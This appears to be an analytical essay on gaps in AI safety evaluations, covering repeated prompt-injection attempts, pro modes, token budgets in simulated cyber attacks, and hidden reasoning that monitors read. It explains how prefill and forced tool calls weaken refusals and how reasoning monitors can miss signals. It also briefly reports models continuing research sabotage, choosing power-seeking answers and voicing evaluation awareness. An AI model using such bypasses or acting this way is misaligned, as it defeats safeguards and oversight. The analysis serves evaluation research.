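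How much a safeguard appears to help also depends on whether the test counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic can add probes that inspect tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. In the Shade coding test of Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success only fell from 31 to 18. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes again cut the share of successful attempts by about 78%, from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios only fell from 38 to 36. In that second test, the probes would hardly hinder an attacker with 200 attempts. Anthropic considers the setup far more favourable to attackers than real life, since Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test. That is a fair objection to the absolute numbers, but a weaker reason to prefer the per-attempt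 figure, because the number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the product.

Other developers have been slower to report results this way. A VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gave a single prompt-injection score, while Google's Gemini 3 documents gave none. Meta's evaluation covered 97 agent tasks but didn't show how the results changed with more attempts. OpenAI's later Astra card does give a success rate at 15 attempts, the 8.5% mentioned earlier.

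### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A developer can run thousands of tests before release, but customers may send billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at that scale from a much smaller number of tests.

Their method starts from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is often above zero, though small, even for queries that the model nearly always refuses, so a tester can learn something from a query that has never produced a failure. The team measures it for a few hundred queries, keeps the ten highest values and studies how the maximum grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the value that only one query in n exceeds, the team found that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n. This relationship plots as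 a straight line on logarithmic axes, which can be extended to larger n.

A made-up example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the next values are 2.67 and 1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries should then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

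To test the method, the team asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries from a prompt, and used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. In most experiments, the team calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute than generating thousands of answers.

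On average, Jones and colleagues' forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries missed by a factor of about 250. Of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, but a minority of very bad ones raised the average error. Their method also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the simpler one.

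They also ran a smaller check that is closer to what a customer would see. They drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and forecasts of whether any query would fail more than half the time were right 75% of the time. In a separate test with 100,000 system prompts, the method also did well at forecasting how often the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. But that test used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it would do with tools.

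The results are encouraging for ordinary use, where next month's requests resemble last month's. The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt. They also never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six. A forecast also depends on its settings. The team sampled at a temperature of 1 from models that are now old, and a change in reasoning effort could shift the whole line. Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat the version that takes less compute on the newest models, since providers no longer return log probabilities for them.

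### How pro modes work

A customer who makes 50 attempts still has to pick the right answer. In a pro mode, the provider does the extra work and the customer gets one answer. When OpenAI introduced o1-pro, it explained that high reasoning effort makes a model think longer in a single turn, while o1-pro uses techniques beyond this. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) described the pro version as the same model with "parallel test time compute", meaning that several lines of reasoning run at once.

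OpenAI used to offer pro as a separate model that customers chose by name. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, customers instead set a field in the request to standard or pro. OpenAI charges the model's normal rate for all the tokens used to produce the final answer. It says only that pro mode "performs more model work", so outsiders don't know how many runs there are, how the system chooses between them, or whether it combines parts of several.

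Google's Deep Think is a similar product. Google has described it as generating many ideas in parallel, then revising or combining them.

### The dispute over testing them

OpenAI didn't publish a separate system card for o3-pro in June 2025. It said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected that the document is called a system card because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons to skip a full assessment, such as results that barely differed, but thought it should say so openly. He also worried that loose processes become more dangerous as models improve. The commentator thezvi wanted to see o3-pro's own results on the charts, since they presumably differed from o3's.

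Two months later, the GPT-5 card partly met Brundage's request. OpenAI stated that it considered the thinking model's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro version and therefore hadn't rerun the tests. It did test the pro version on biology, because the thinking model was near the High threshold there and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel computation can raise scores on some tests.

For later pro models, OpenAI seems to have relied on the same reasoning but explained it less clearly. Making pro a request field makes the question easier to overlook, because there is no longer a separate launch when someone might ask for a card. Google, by contrast, gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own model card in August 2025. It reported that Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on content safety but refused harmless requests more often. This is only one product, but it shows that refusals can change.

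The best argument for OpenAI's position is that a determined customer could always build something like a pro mode by sending the same prompt many times and asking another model to choose the best answer. If the standard model is safe even when a hostile user does this, the provider's own version shouldn't add much danger. But a developer that reports one attempt per task, or an average over several, hasn't tested whether the standard model is safe under those conditions.

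The customer's version is also likely to be weaker, because a provider can use the full reasoning from every run to select an answer, and customers never see that reasoning. Someone without laboratory training can ask for 50 protocols but can't tell which one would work, so a system that picks well could help them far more than repetition would. That made biology a sensible place for OpenAI to make its exception.

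### Testing the proxy claim

Suppose a pro mode makes eight independent runs of a model and returns one of the answers. On a hard question, each run has a 20% chance of being correct. On a harmful request, each run has a 10% chance of complying. The result depends heavily on how the system chooses:

| How the system chooses from eight runs | Correct answer | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 10% |
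| Takes the correct or compliant answer if there is one | 83% | 57% |
| Gives that answer only if at least five runs agree on it | 1% | 0.04% |

The standard model's one-attempt score can be a poor proxy for a pro mode's ability, but its pass@8 is a reasonable upper limit for any system that only picks one of eight finished answers. A developer that already reports pass@k on its dangerous-capability tests has therefore covered much of what such a pro mode could do. Pass@k doesn't cover a system that merges answers, because that system might combine steps from different runs to solve a problem that no single run solved.

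OpenAI's decision to retest only near a threshold is reasonable, but whether a score counts as near should depend on the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a model scores 5% on a single run. If the model always solves the same 5% of the questions, eight runs leave the score at 5%. If it has a 5% chance on every question, choosing a correct answer whenever one of the eight runs produces it would raise the score to about 34%. As with refusal rates, distinguishing the two cases requires the number of correct answers for each question.

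For refusals, the proxy claim is much weaker, because the standard model's refusal rate doesn't show whether the pro mode will refuse more or less often. Developers presumably build the selection step to prefer correct and complete answers. On a harmful request, that step might score a refusal as incomplete and choose the one run that complied. It might instead have been trained to favor the refusal, as Google's report of more refusals in Deep Think would suggest. Classifiers add another unknown, since a provider could apply them to every hidden run or only to the answer it returns. The simplest way to find out is to send the harmful requests through the pro mode. Refusal tests are short, so this would take far less compute than rerunning long tests of ability.

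When parallel runs can use tools to act on the outside world, selecting the best answer doesn't undo what the discarded runs did. If each run had a 1% chance of deleting the wrong file, eight runs would have about an 8% chance of deleting it at least once, and the customer might still receive a good answer from one of the other runs.

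## Token budgets in long agent tasks

Repeated attempts and pro modes spread extra work over several runs, but an agent can put all of it into a single run that lasts for hours. The token budget, which is the total number of tokens the model may use over all its calls on the task, affects how far such a run gets. UK AISI stops its longest cyber tests at 100 million tokens, and some models were still making progress at that point. At list prices, a customer could buy ten times as many tokens on GPT-6 Astra for about $2,000.

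### How one request becomes a thousand calls

An agent asked to find out why a program crashes may make hundreds of tool calls, and after each one the customer's software sends the whole conversation back to the model. Total token use therefore grows much faster than the conversation does. If the conversation starts at s tokens and grows by g tokens per call, N calls read this many tokens in total:

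N × s + g × N(N − 1)/2

If a conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 3,000 with each call, the model reads about 770,000 tokens over 20 calls and about 62 million over 200. After 200 calls, the conversation is only about 600,000 tokens long, so most of a large budget goes to rereading old text. Providers can cache that text and charge much less for it.

Summarising old context slows this growth. In the main tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026), the model replaces earlier turns with a summary whenever the conversation passes 130,000 tokens. If each summary brings the conversation back to 10,000 tokens, the model reads an average of about 70,000 tokens per call. A budget of 10 million tokens then allows about 140 calls, and 100 million allows about 1,400.

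### Limits on the length of a run

API token limits apply to parts of a run and don't have to end it. OpenAI caps Astra's output at 128,000 tokens per call and its context window at 1.05 million tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic has almost the same limits for Fable 5.2. When a call runs out of output tokens, OpenAI marks the response as incomplete, and the customer's software can make another call. When the context fills up, the software can summarise it and carry on. Astra customers have a financial reason to summarise much earlier, because OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

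A summary can leave out details that the agent needs later. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with several agent programs, and a simple one with automatic summaries seemed to do worse than METR's usual program. With OpenAI's own Codex program, the model's 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time) was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual program. The tasks weren't identical, and METR had put far more work into its usual program than into the simple one, so summarising may not be the cause. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the choice of program can matter as much as the budget.

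The customer's software can also set a budget for the whole task by counting the tokens used and stopping at any chosen total. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens and a customer who stops at a billion may send the same kinds of individual requests.

As with repeated attempts, rate limits mainly slow the customer down, and the main limit on most long tasks is how much the customer is willing to pay. On Astra, OpenAI allows 1 million tokens a minute on the lowest tier and 40 million on the highest, and raises a customer's tier automatically as they use and spend more. If all input counts towards the limit, 100 million tokens take at least 100 minutes on the lowest tier. A single agent couldn't use 40 million a minute, because each call has to wait for the one before, but a customer on the highest tier could run dozens of agents at once.

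### UK AISI's simulated network attack

Some of the best evidence on large budgets comes from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The table combines the April 2026 results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* with two later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

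| Model | Runs to 10M tokens | Runs to 100M tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 each | None | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 each | 5 each | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 each | 10 each | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 10 | 6 |

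The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, the two versions of Mythos Preview would therefore never have finished it, instead of finishing three and six times. A tester who counted only finished attacks would have seen no difference between them and GPT-4o.

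AISI plots the average number of steps against tokens on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in tokens takes up the same width. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the older models' curves flatten early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply after the first million tokens. Beyond 10 million tokens, some curves average five runs instead of 10 or 15, so a change near that point may partly reflect which runs continued.

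Some models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, while others had levelled off. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving. McFadyen and colleagues checked five models, including the newer version of Mythos Preview, and found that three were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off and seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, but one still below 32 steps.

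Their definition of levelling off is strict. They measure the gain between half the limit and the full limit, and call growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run raises the average by about 0.6 points, or about 2 points per tenfold increase. A curve therefore counts as level only if no run completes another step after 50 million tokens. A level curve is good evidence that these runs were stuck, but much weaker evidence about what another run might do.

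The simulation also doesn't penalize actions that would set off alarms, so an agent loses nothing but tokens by continuing to search. On a monitored network, each extra action gives defenders another chance to detect the agent.

### Shorter tasks and METR's limits

UK AISI has also given ten models 71 narrower hacking tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. In an earlier test with the company Irregular, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

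A fixed budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any model needed. Token use grew roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

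The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI estimates that the best current models have an 80% time horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's suite in May was 12 hours. The estimated trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI has kept the lower limit to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. For example, with 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks estimated to take over eight hours. It always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

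METR's results for older models are quite different. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because its software needed more tokens per action with OpenAI's newer interface. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, and METR concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets. Some models' scores rose slightly near the end of the budget because the software reminded them to submit an answer before their tokens ran out.

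The two sets of results are compatible if the older models mostly got stuck before they ran out of tokens. Newer models can use longer runs, so a limit that was generous in November 2025 may now be too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current procedure as six runs per task up to a token and time limit, followed by a check that the model had enough tokens. This check is useful, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A larger token budget alone can't fix that, because the suite would also need longer tasks.

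Extra tokens help much less on some other tests. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although they used only 12 of them. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added about 0.3 points. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when the model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

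Testers can also divide the same token total in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total, and counted a question as solved if any run solved it. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was 42% with one long run and 61% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, however, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs. These tests also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call. Customers of newer models can raise the effort level and the total budget together, and tests that raise only one of them don't cover that combination.

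### What a run costs

In its work with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a 50-million-token limit and less than $60 for the most expensive. Spending ten times as much would come to about $100 for an average run and up to $600 for the most expensive, at the prices of the models AISI used.

For current models, the cost depends heavily on the mix of tokens. This example assumes that 95% of the budget is cached input, 4% is new input and 1% is output, including reasoning. For the agent described earlier, the output share is about 700 tokens per call. On Astra, OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for cached input, $12.50 for new input that it writes to the cache, and $50 for output. A run of 100 million tokens with this mix costs $95 + $50 + $50, or $195.

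| Total tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $19.50 | $9.10 | $5.50 |
| 50 million | $97.50 | $45.50 | $27.50 |
| 100 million | $195 | $91 | $55 |
| 500 million | $975 | $455 | $275 |
| 1 billion | $1,950 | $910 | $550 |

The Claude figures use Anthropic's ordinary price for new input, so a surcharge for writing to the cache would raise them slightly. Without any caching, the 100-million-token run on Astra would cost $1,040. If output made up 3% of the tokens and cached input 93%, the run would cost $293. The same number of tokens may represent different amounts of work on different models.

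Individual users can afford larger token budgets per run than testers can easily apply across a whole benchmark, because a tester has to pay for many runs while an attacker may care about only one target. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each on Astra would cost about $35,000 if every run used its full 50 million tokens. Ten times that budget would cost about $350,000, which is a lot for one part of a safety assessment. A single run of 500 million tokens would cost an attacker $975.

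Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A run of 100 million tokens costs $91 at the price in the table, and would cost the same with Mythos 5.2. If three out of ten such runs succeeded, each success would cost about $300. With a limit of 10 million tokens, each attempt would be much cheaper, but AISI's results suggest that none would succeed. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises once extra tokens mostly extend runs that have already gone wrong.

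These amounts are small compared with what a successful attack could be worth. AISI reports that one frontier model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step attack that let an ordinary user access other users' data. The whole project cost less than £1,000. However, a large budget helps an attacker only if the provider's safeguards let the run continue, and Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every ExploitBench run.

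### What a rising curve implies

If a model's score is still rising when a test reaches its token limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a user with a larger budget can repeat the test and keep going. The results don't show how much further the score would rise, since the remaining tasks might need only a few more tokens or might be beyond the model at any budget.

AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At 500 million tokens, the model would succeed about 48% of the time if the trend continued, but still 30% if the gains stopped at 50 million. A developer with a safety threshold of 40% couldn't tell from the results up to 50 million tokens whether the model would exceed it at 500 million.

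*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. Extrapolating in a straight line from smaller budgets therefore probably overestimates performance at very large ones, while assuming that new models will level off where last year's did probably underestimates their largest useful budget. On MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used as many as a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

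Testers can narrow the range by recording why failed runs ended. On TerminalBench, when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, 65.8% of runs succeeded and 13.2% ran out of tokens. The other 21% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens alone could therefore have raised the success rate to at most 79%. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs ran out of tokens, so more tokens could have added at most 0.3 percentage points. These limits apply only to the procedure used, because a better agent program might have succeeded in some of the runs where the model repeated itself. Anthropic's Fable 5 card leaves out the token limit for most of the safety tests compared earlier, so it is hard to tell how many of the failed runs in those tests ran out of tokens.

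## Reasoning that users cannot read or edit

The 100-million-token run on GPT-6 Astra priced above includes about $50 of output, some of which is reasoning that the customer can't read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the original reasoning and offer at most a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit what customers can do with old reasoning, and Anthropic no longer lets them write the start of the model's reply. These limits probably prevent some misuse, but they also leave customers and independent researchers unable to check any safety finding that depends on reading the original reasoning.

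### What each party can read

The table shows what a customer's program receives from each provider's current models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| By default | No readable reasoning | No readable reasoning | No readable reasoning |
| On request | Summary | Summary, or progress updates only | Summary |
| To send back in later turns | Encrypted reasoning, or a reference to a stored copy | Encrypted reasoning | Encrypted reasoning |

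OpenAI's customers ask for a summary of the model's reasoning in the request, and may first have to verify their organisation. In OpenAI's sample response to "What is the capital of France?", the summary has four sentences, and one of them is about whether to mention the city's history, art and culture. The one-sentence answer mentions none of these. The "auto" setting selects the most detailed summariser available for the model, so the same request could return a different kind of summary after an update.

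Anthropic has three display options for reasoning. The default on its newer models, "omitted", returns an empty block where the reasoning would be. "Summarized" returns a summary written by a different model from the one the customer is paying for. "Updates" returns only the short notes that some models write between tool calls about what they have found and what they will do next. According to Anthropic, no option returns the original reasoning or lowers the bill.

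Progress updates help users follow an agent's work, but they are a poor substitute for its reasoning because the model writes them for an audience. Models also write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, where users have the most to follow. With the "summarized" setting, updates and reasoning summaries arrive in the same form, so researchers can't tell them apart.

Google also leaves summaries off by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that each reasoning step includes an encrypted signature, but the summary may be empty because the model reasoned too briefly or the content was an image. An empty summary is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't reason.

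Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

AI companies can read their models' original reasoning. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI monitors complete runs of Astra inside the company, including the reasoning. But for customers whose contracts rule out data storage, OpenAI decrypts earlier reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it, so anyone investigating an incident later would have no stored reasoning to read. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5.2 to accept 30-day data retention unless it expressly agrees otherwise.

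Outside testers see only what the developer lets them see. Apollo, for example, could read Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic may give outside testers a version of a model without harmlessness training, but access to the model's reasoning is granted separately. Readers of a system card need to know about both kinds of access.

### Why providers hide the original

The best-documented reason is to protect against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning is especially valuable for this because it shows how the model reached an answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that unauthorised distillation often runs on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI also describes its limits on reusing reasoning as a safeguard against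 distillation.

Anthropic doesn't give figures for how much copying it has detected or prevented. But the new rules break some customers' programs, and the company probably wouldn't accept that to fix a minor problem. Its commercial interest and the safety argument are both reasons for the rules, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Safety is another stated reason for hiding reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written for o3 and o4-mini, says that users see reasoning only in summarised form "for safety", but does not explain further. A plausible explanation is that a model may work through harmful details before leaving them out of its answer. Anthropic's API can also return part of the reasoning in blocks encrypted specifically for safety.

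Third, hiding the reasoning may keep it useful for monitoring. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it argued that monitoring the reasoning works only if the model is free to express it unaltered. If customers could read the reasoning, a developer would have an incentive to train it to look polite and harmless, which would make it unreliable for monitoring. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding it.

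This argument works only if the developer leaves the reasoning alone during training, which outsiders can't check because the reasoning is hidden. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Anthropic reports what it calls weak evidence of the same problem in Mythos 5.1.

All three reasons are much stronger against showing reasoning to every customer than against showing it to a few vetted researchers. A researcher who reads 1,000 transcripts under contract can't train a competitive model on them, and a small group of specialists would put little pressure on a developer to make the text presentable. A developer could manage the remaining practical objections, such as staff time and the risk of leaks.

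### How much a summary preserves

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer, and a summary may not reflect the written reasoning. Researchers have mostly studied the first problem.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if someone reading it can detect bad behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness is often wrongly treated as progress on monitorability. A monitor can fail because the reasoning is unfaithful, or because the task is too hard for that monitor to judge. In the paper's security test, a jury of language models did poorly even though it could see the reference answer. Experts or monitors with better tools might have done better, so the paper recommends reporting the monitor and procedure used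 with every result.

That advice implies that a result from a monitor that read the original reasoning may not hold for a customer who reads a summary, because the customer has less text and usually less expertise.

Shorter text can still be informative. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. Monitorability was mostly preserved, but faithfulness mostly fell, mainly because the models' final answers became less consistent and not because the reasoning lost information. Some methods cut the reasoning by 40% to 65% without reducing faithfulness. These results are mildly encouraging for summaries, but the models in the study learned to reason briefly, while a summary comes from a second model that shortens finished reasoning.

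There seems to be no published comparison of providers' summaries with the original reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas but doesn't give a measurement. For a closed model, only someone with access to both texts could measure this.

A summary can preserve the key ideas and still leave out what a safety researcher is looking for. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning while fixing a program, including a 30-token remark that the task looks like a test. A good summary might well omit the remark, because it makes up only 0.15% of the text and has nothing to do with the bug.

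Omissions can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A mentions being tested in 40% of runs and model B in 28%. If the summaries retain half of A's mentions and 80% of B's, someone reading only the summaries would find mentions in 20% of A's runs and about 22% of B's, and conclude that B mentions being tested more often.

A developer could measure this loss without revealing any reasoning. It could take 200 runs in which the original reasoning contains such a mention, count how many summaries keep it, and publish the percentage. The margin of error would be at most about 7 points. The developer would need to repeat the check whenever it changed the summariser, since it can make such changes without releasing a new model.

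### Findings that outsiders cannot repeat

Customers can repeat many safety tests without reading any reasoning, because they can see whether a model answers a harmful request, deletes the wrong file or uses credentials it shouldn't. Without the reasoning, they can't check why a model behaved as it did, for example whether it failed a task deliberately or because it lacked the ability.

Rates of evaluation awareness are the clearest example of a result that customers cannot fully check. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voices suspicion of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. A customer checking this could read the answers and summaries, but would miss mentions that appear only in the original reasoning. OpenAI's tests of how well a monitor can detect sabotage by reading Astra's reasoning are even harder to repeat,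 because the reasoning is the main thing being tested.

Asking the model to explain itself in its answer doesn't reveal its internal reasoning, because the explanation is new text written for the user. Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to get the reasoning this way. These refusals have their own category, "reasoning_extraction", and Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't retry them on another model. If a tester adds "show your full reasoning" to the harmful prompts in an ordinary refusal test, some of the refusals may have nothing to do with the harm, so the tester has to record the category of each one.

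Researchers can read the full reasoning of many open-weight models, but their findings may not apply to a closed model that was trained differently. For closed models, the public has to trust the developer and the few outside groups it gives access to. This is better than trusting the developer alone if those groups can publish what they find. Their working conditions also matter. Apollo, for example, had only three days with Astra.

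### Prefill and forced tool calls

Older APIs let developers end a request with the beginning of a reply, called a prefill, which the model continued as if it had written those words itself. Developers used prefills for harmless purposes, such as starting the reply with an opening bracket to get structured data.

Prefill can also weaken refusals. In the two-continuation example from the section on temperature, the model had a 98.2% chance of starting a refusal. If the customer writes the opening of a compliant answer, the model can refuse only by stopping partway through that answer. A model whose safety training mostly affects its first few words would do this badly.

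Anthropic rejects prefill on Claude Mythos Preview and on all its models from Claude 4.6 onward, so customers have to use system prompt instructions or structured outputs instead. Customers also can't write the model's reasoning. When a program sends back a reasoning block whose text was omitted, Anthropic's server reconstructs the original from the encrypted copy and ignores any text the customer put in the empty field.

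A forced tool call restricts the start of a response in a similar way, since the model can't begin with a refusal in plain text. On models that allow forced calls, the response starts with the call and contains no reasoning block. Customers of Claude Fable 5 can't switch reasoning off, but they can make the model act without reasoning first by forcing a tool call. A tester who assumed that reasoning was literally "always on" would miss this case.

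Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject forced calls. Anthropic tells customers to leave the choice to the model and say in the instructions that the call is required. Unlike the old setting, an instruction lets the model reason first or refuse. Claude Opus 5 still accepts forced calls, so a complete test of that model should include them.

### What happens when a customer edits an earlier message

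Anthropic now also checks whether the conversation before a piece of reasoning has changed. The following example is adapted from the one Anthropic used to introduce the check with Fable 5.1:

1. The customer's program sends the system prompt "You are a coding agent" and the message "Fix the failing test."
2. The model reasons, then asks which file the test is in. The API returns this question along with an empty reasoning block, whose signature contains the encrypted reasoning.
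3. The program sends everything back unchanged and adds the name of the file. The API finds that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages match those that produced the reasoning, and the model continues with its reasoning available.
4. Suppose the program instead changes the first message to "Delete the failing test" and sends the old reasoning back with it. The API finds the mismatch and returns an error saying that the block "is bound to a different conversation". The model doesn't run, and sending the same request again produces the same error.
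5. The customer can undo the edit, remove the reasoning, or choose a setting called "drop_block". With that setting, the API removes the affected block and all later ones, and the model answers the edited conversation without them.

The stated purpose of the check is to prevent someone from reusing reasoning produced under one set of instructions under another, possibly hostile, set. Some changes that look small fail it, while others that could affect behaviour pass:

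| Change between two requests | Reasoning that follows the change |
|---|---|
| Add a message at the end | Still valid |
| Change the effort level or output limit | Still valid |
| Remove the oldest reasoning blocks | Still valid |
| Edit, reorder or delete an earlier message | Invalid |
| Change the system prompt or edit a tool | Invalid |
| Remove a reasoning block from the middle | Invalid |
| Link to an image that has since changed | Invalid |

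A customer can therefore still plan a task at max effort and continue at low effort with the plan intact, which is the untested sequence described in the section on effort. But a program that puts the current time in the system prompt of every request will fail the check on the second turn.

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce the check for every account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic applies it by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse from new accounts. Two researchers with accounts of different ages could therefore run the same experiment on Fable 5.1 and get different results. OpenRouter, an intermediary, says enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

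The check protects the reasoning from editing, but not the visible conversation. A customer who removes all the old reasoning can still change earlier messages, including replies attributed to the model, and the model then reasons afresh about the altered history. In a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 continued research sabotage that someone else had begun. A customer could still present the model with a similar history, though without any reasoning to support the earlier steps.

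Editing also complicates experiments. Suppose a researcher changes one earlier message to see how it affects the model's later behaviour, and the API drops the old reasoning because of the edit. The two runs now differ in both the message and the reasoning, so the researcher can't tell which difference caused any change in behaviour. Removing the reasoning from both runs makes the comparison fairer, but then neither run matches ordinary use, where the model keeps its reasoning.

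The missing reasoning may affect test results. OpenAI found that sending reasoning back to o3 and o4-mini during tool use improved their results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by about 3%. Testers may also not notice that the reasoning is missing. When Anthropic introduced the check on Fable 5.1, its batch service dropped invalid reasoning by default instead of failing the request, so testers who use batches to run thousands of cases cheaply would have had to look for dropped reasoning themselves.

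### Reasoning tied to an account and a model

Both companies also restrict who can reuse a piece of reasoning and on which model. The table compares their rules for the newest models.

| Customer's action | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an earlier message | Error, unless the customer has chosen to drop reasoning | API drops the reasoning |
| Deletes a whole earlier message | Error, unless the customer has chosen to drop reasoning | Reasoning stays if nothing else changed |
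| Continues from an unrelated account or organisation | API drops the reasoning | API drops the reasoning |
| Switches to a less capable model | API drops the reasoning | API drops the reasoning |

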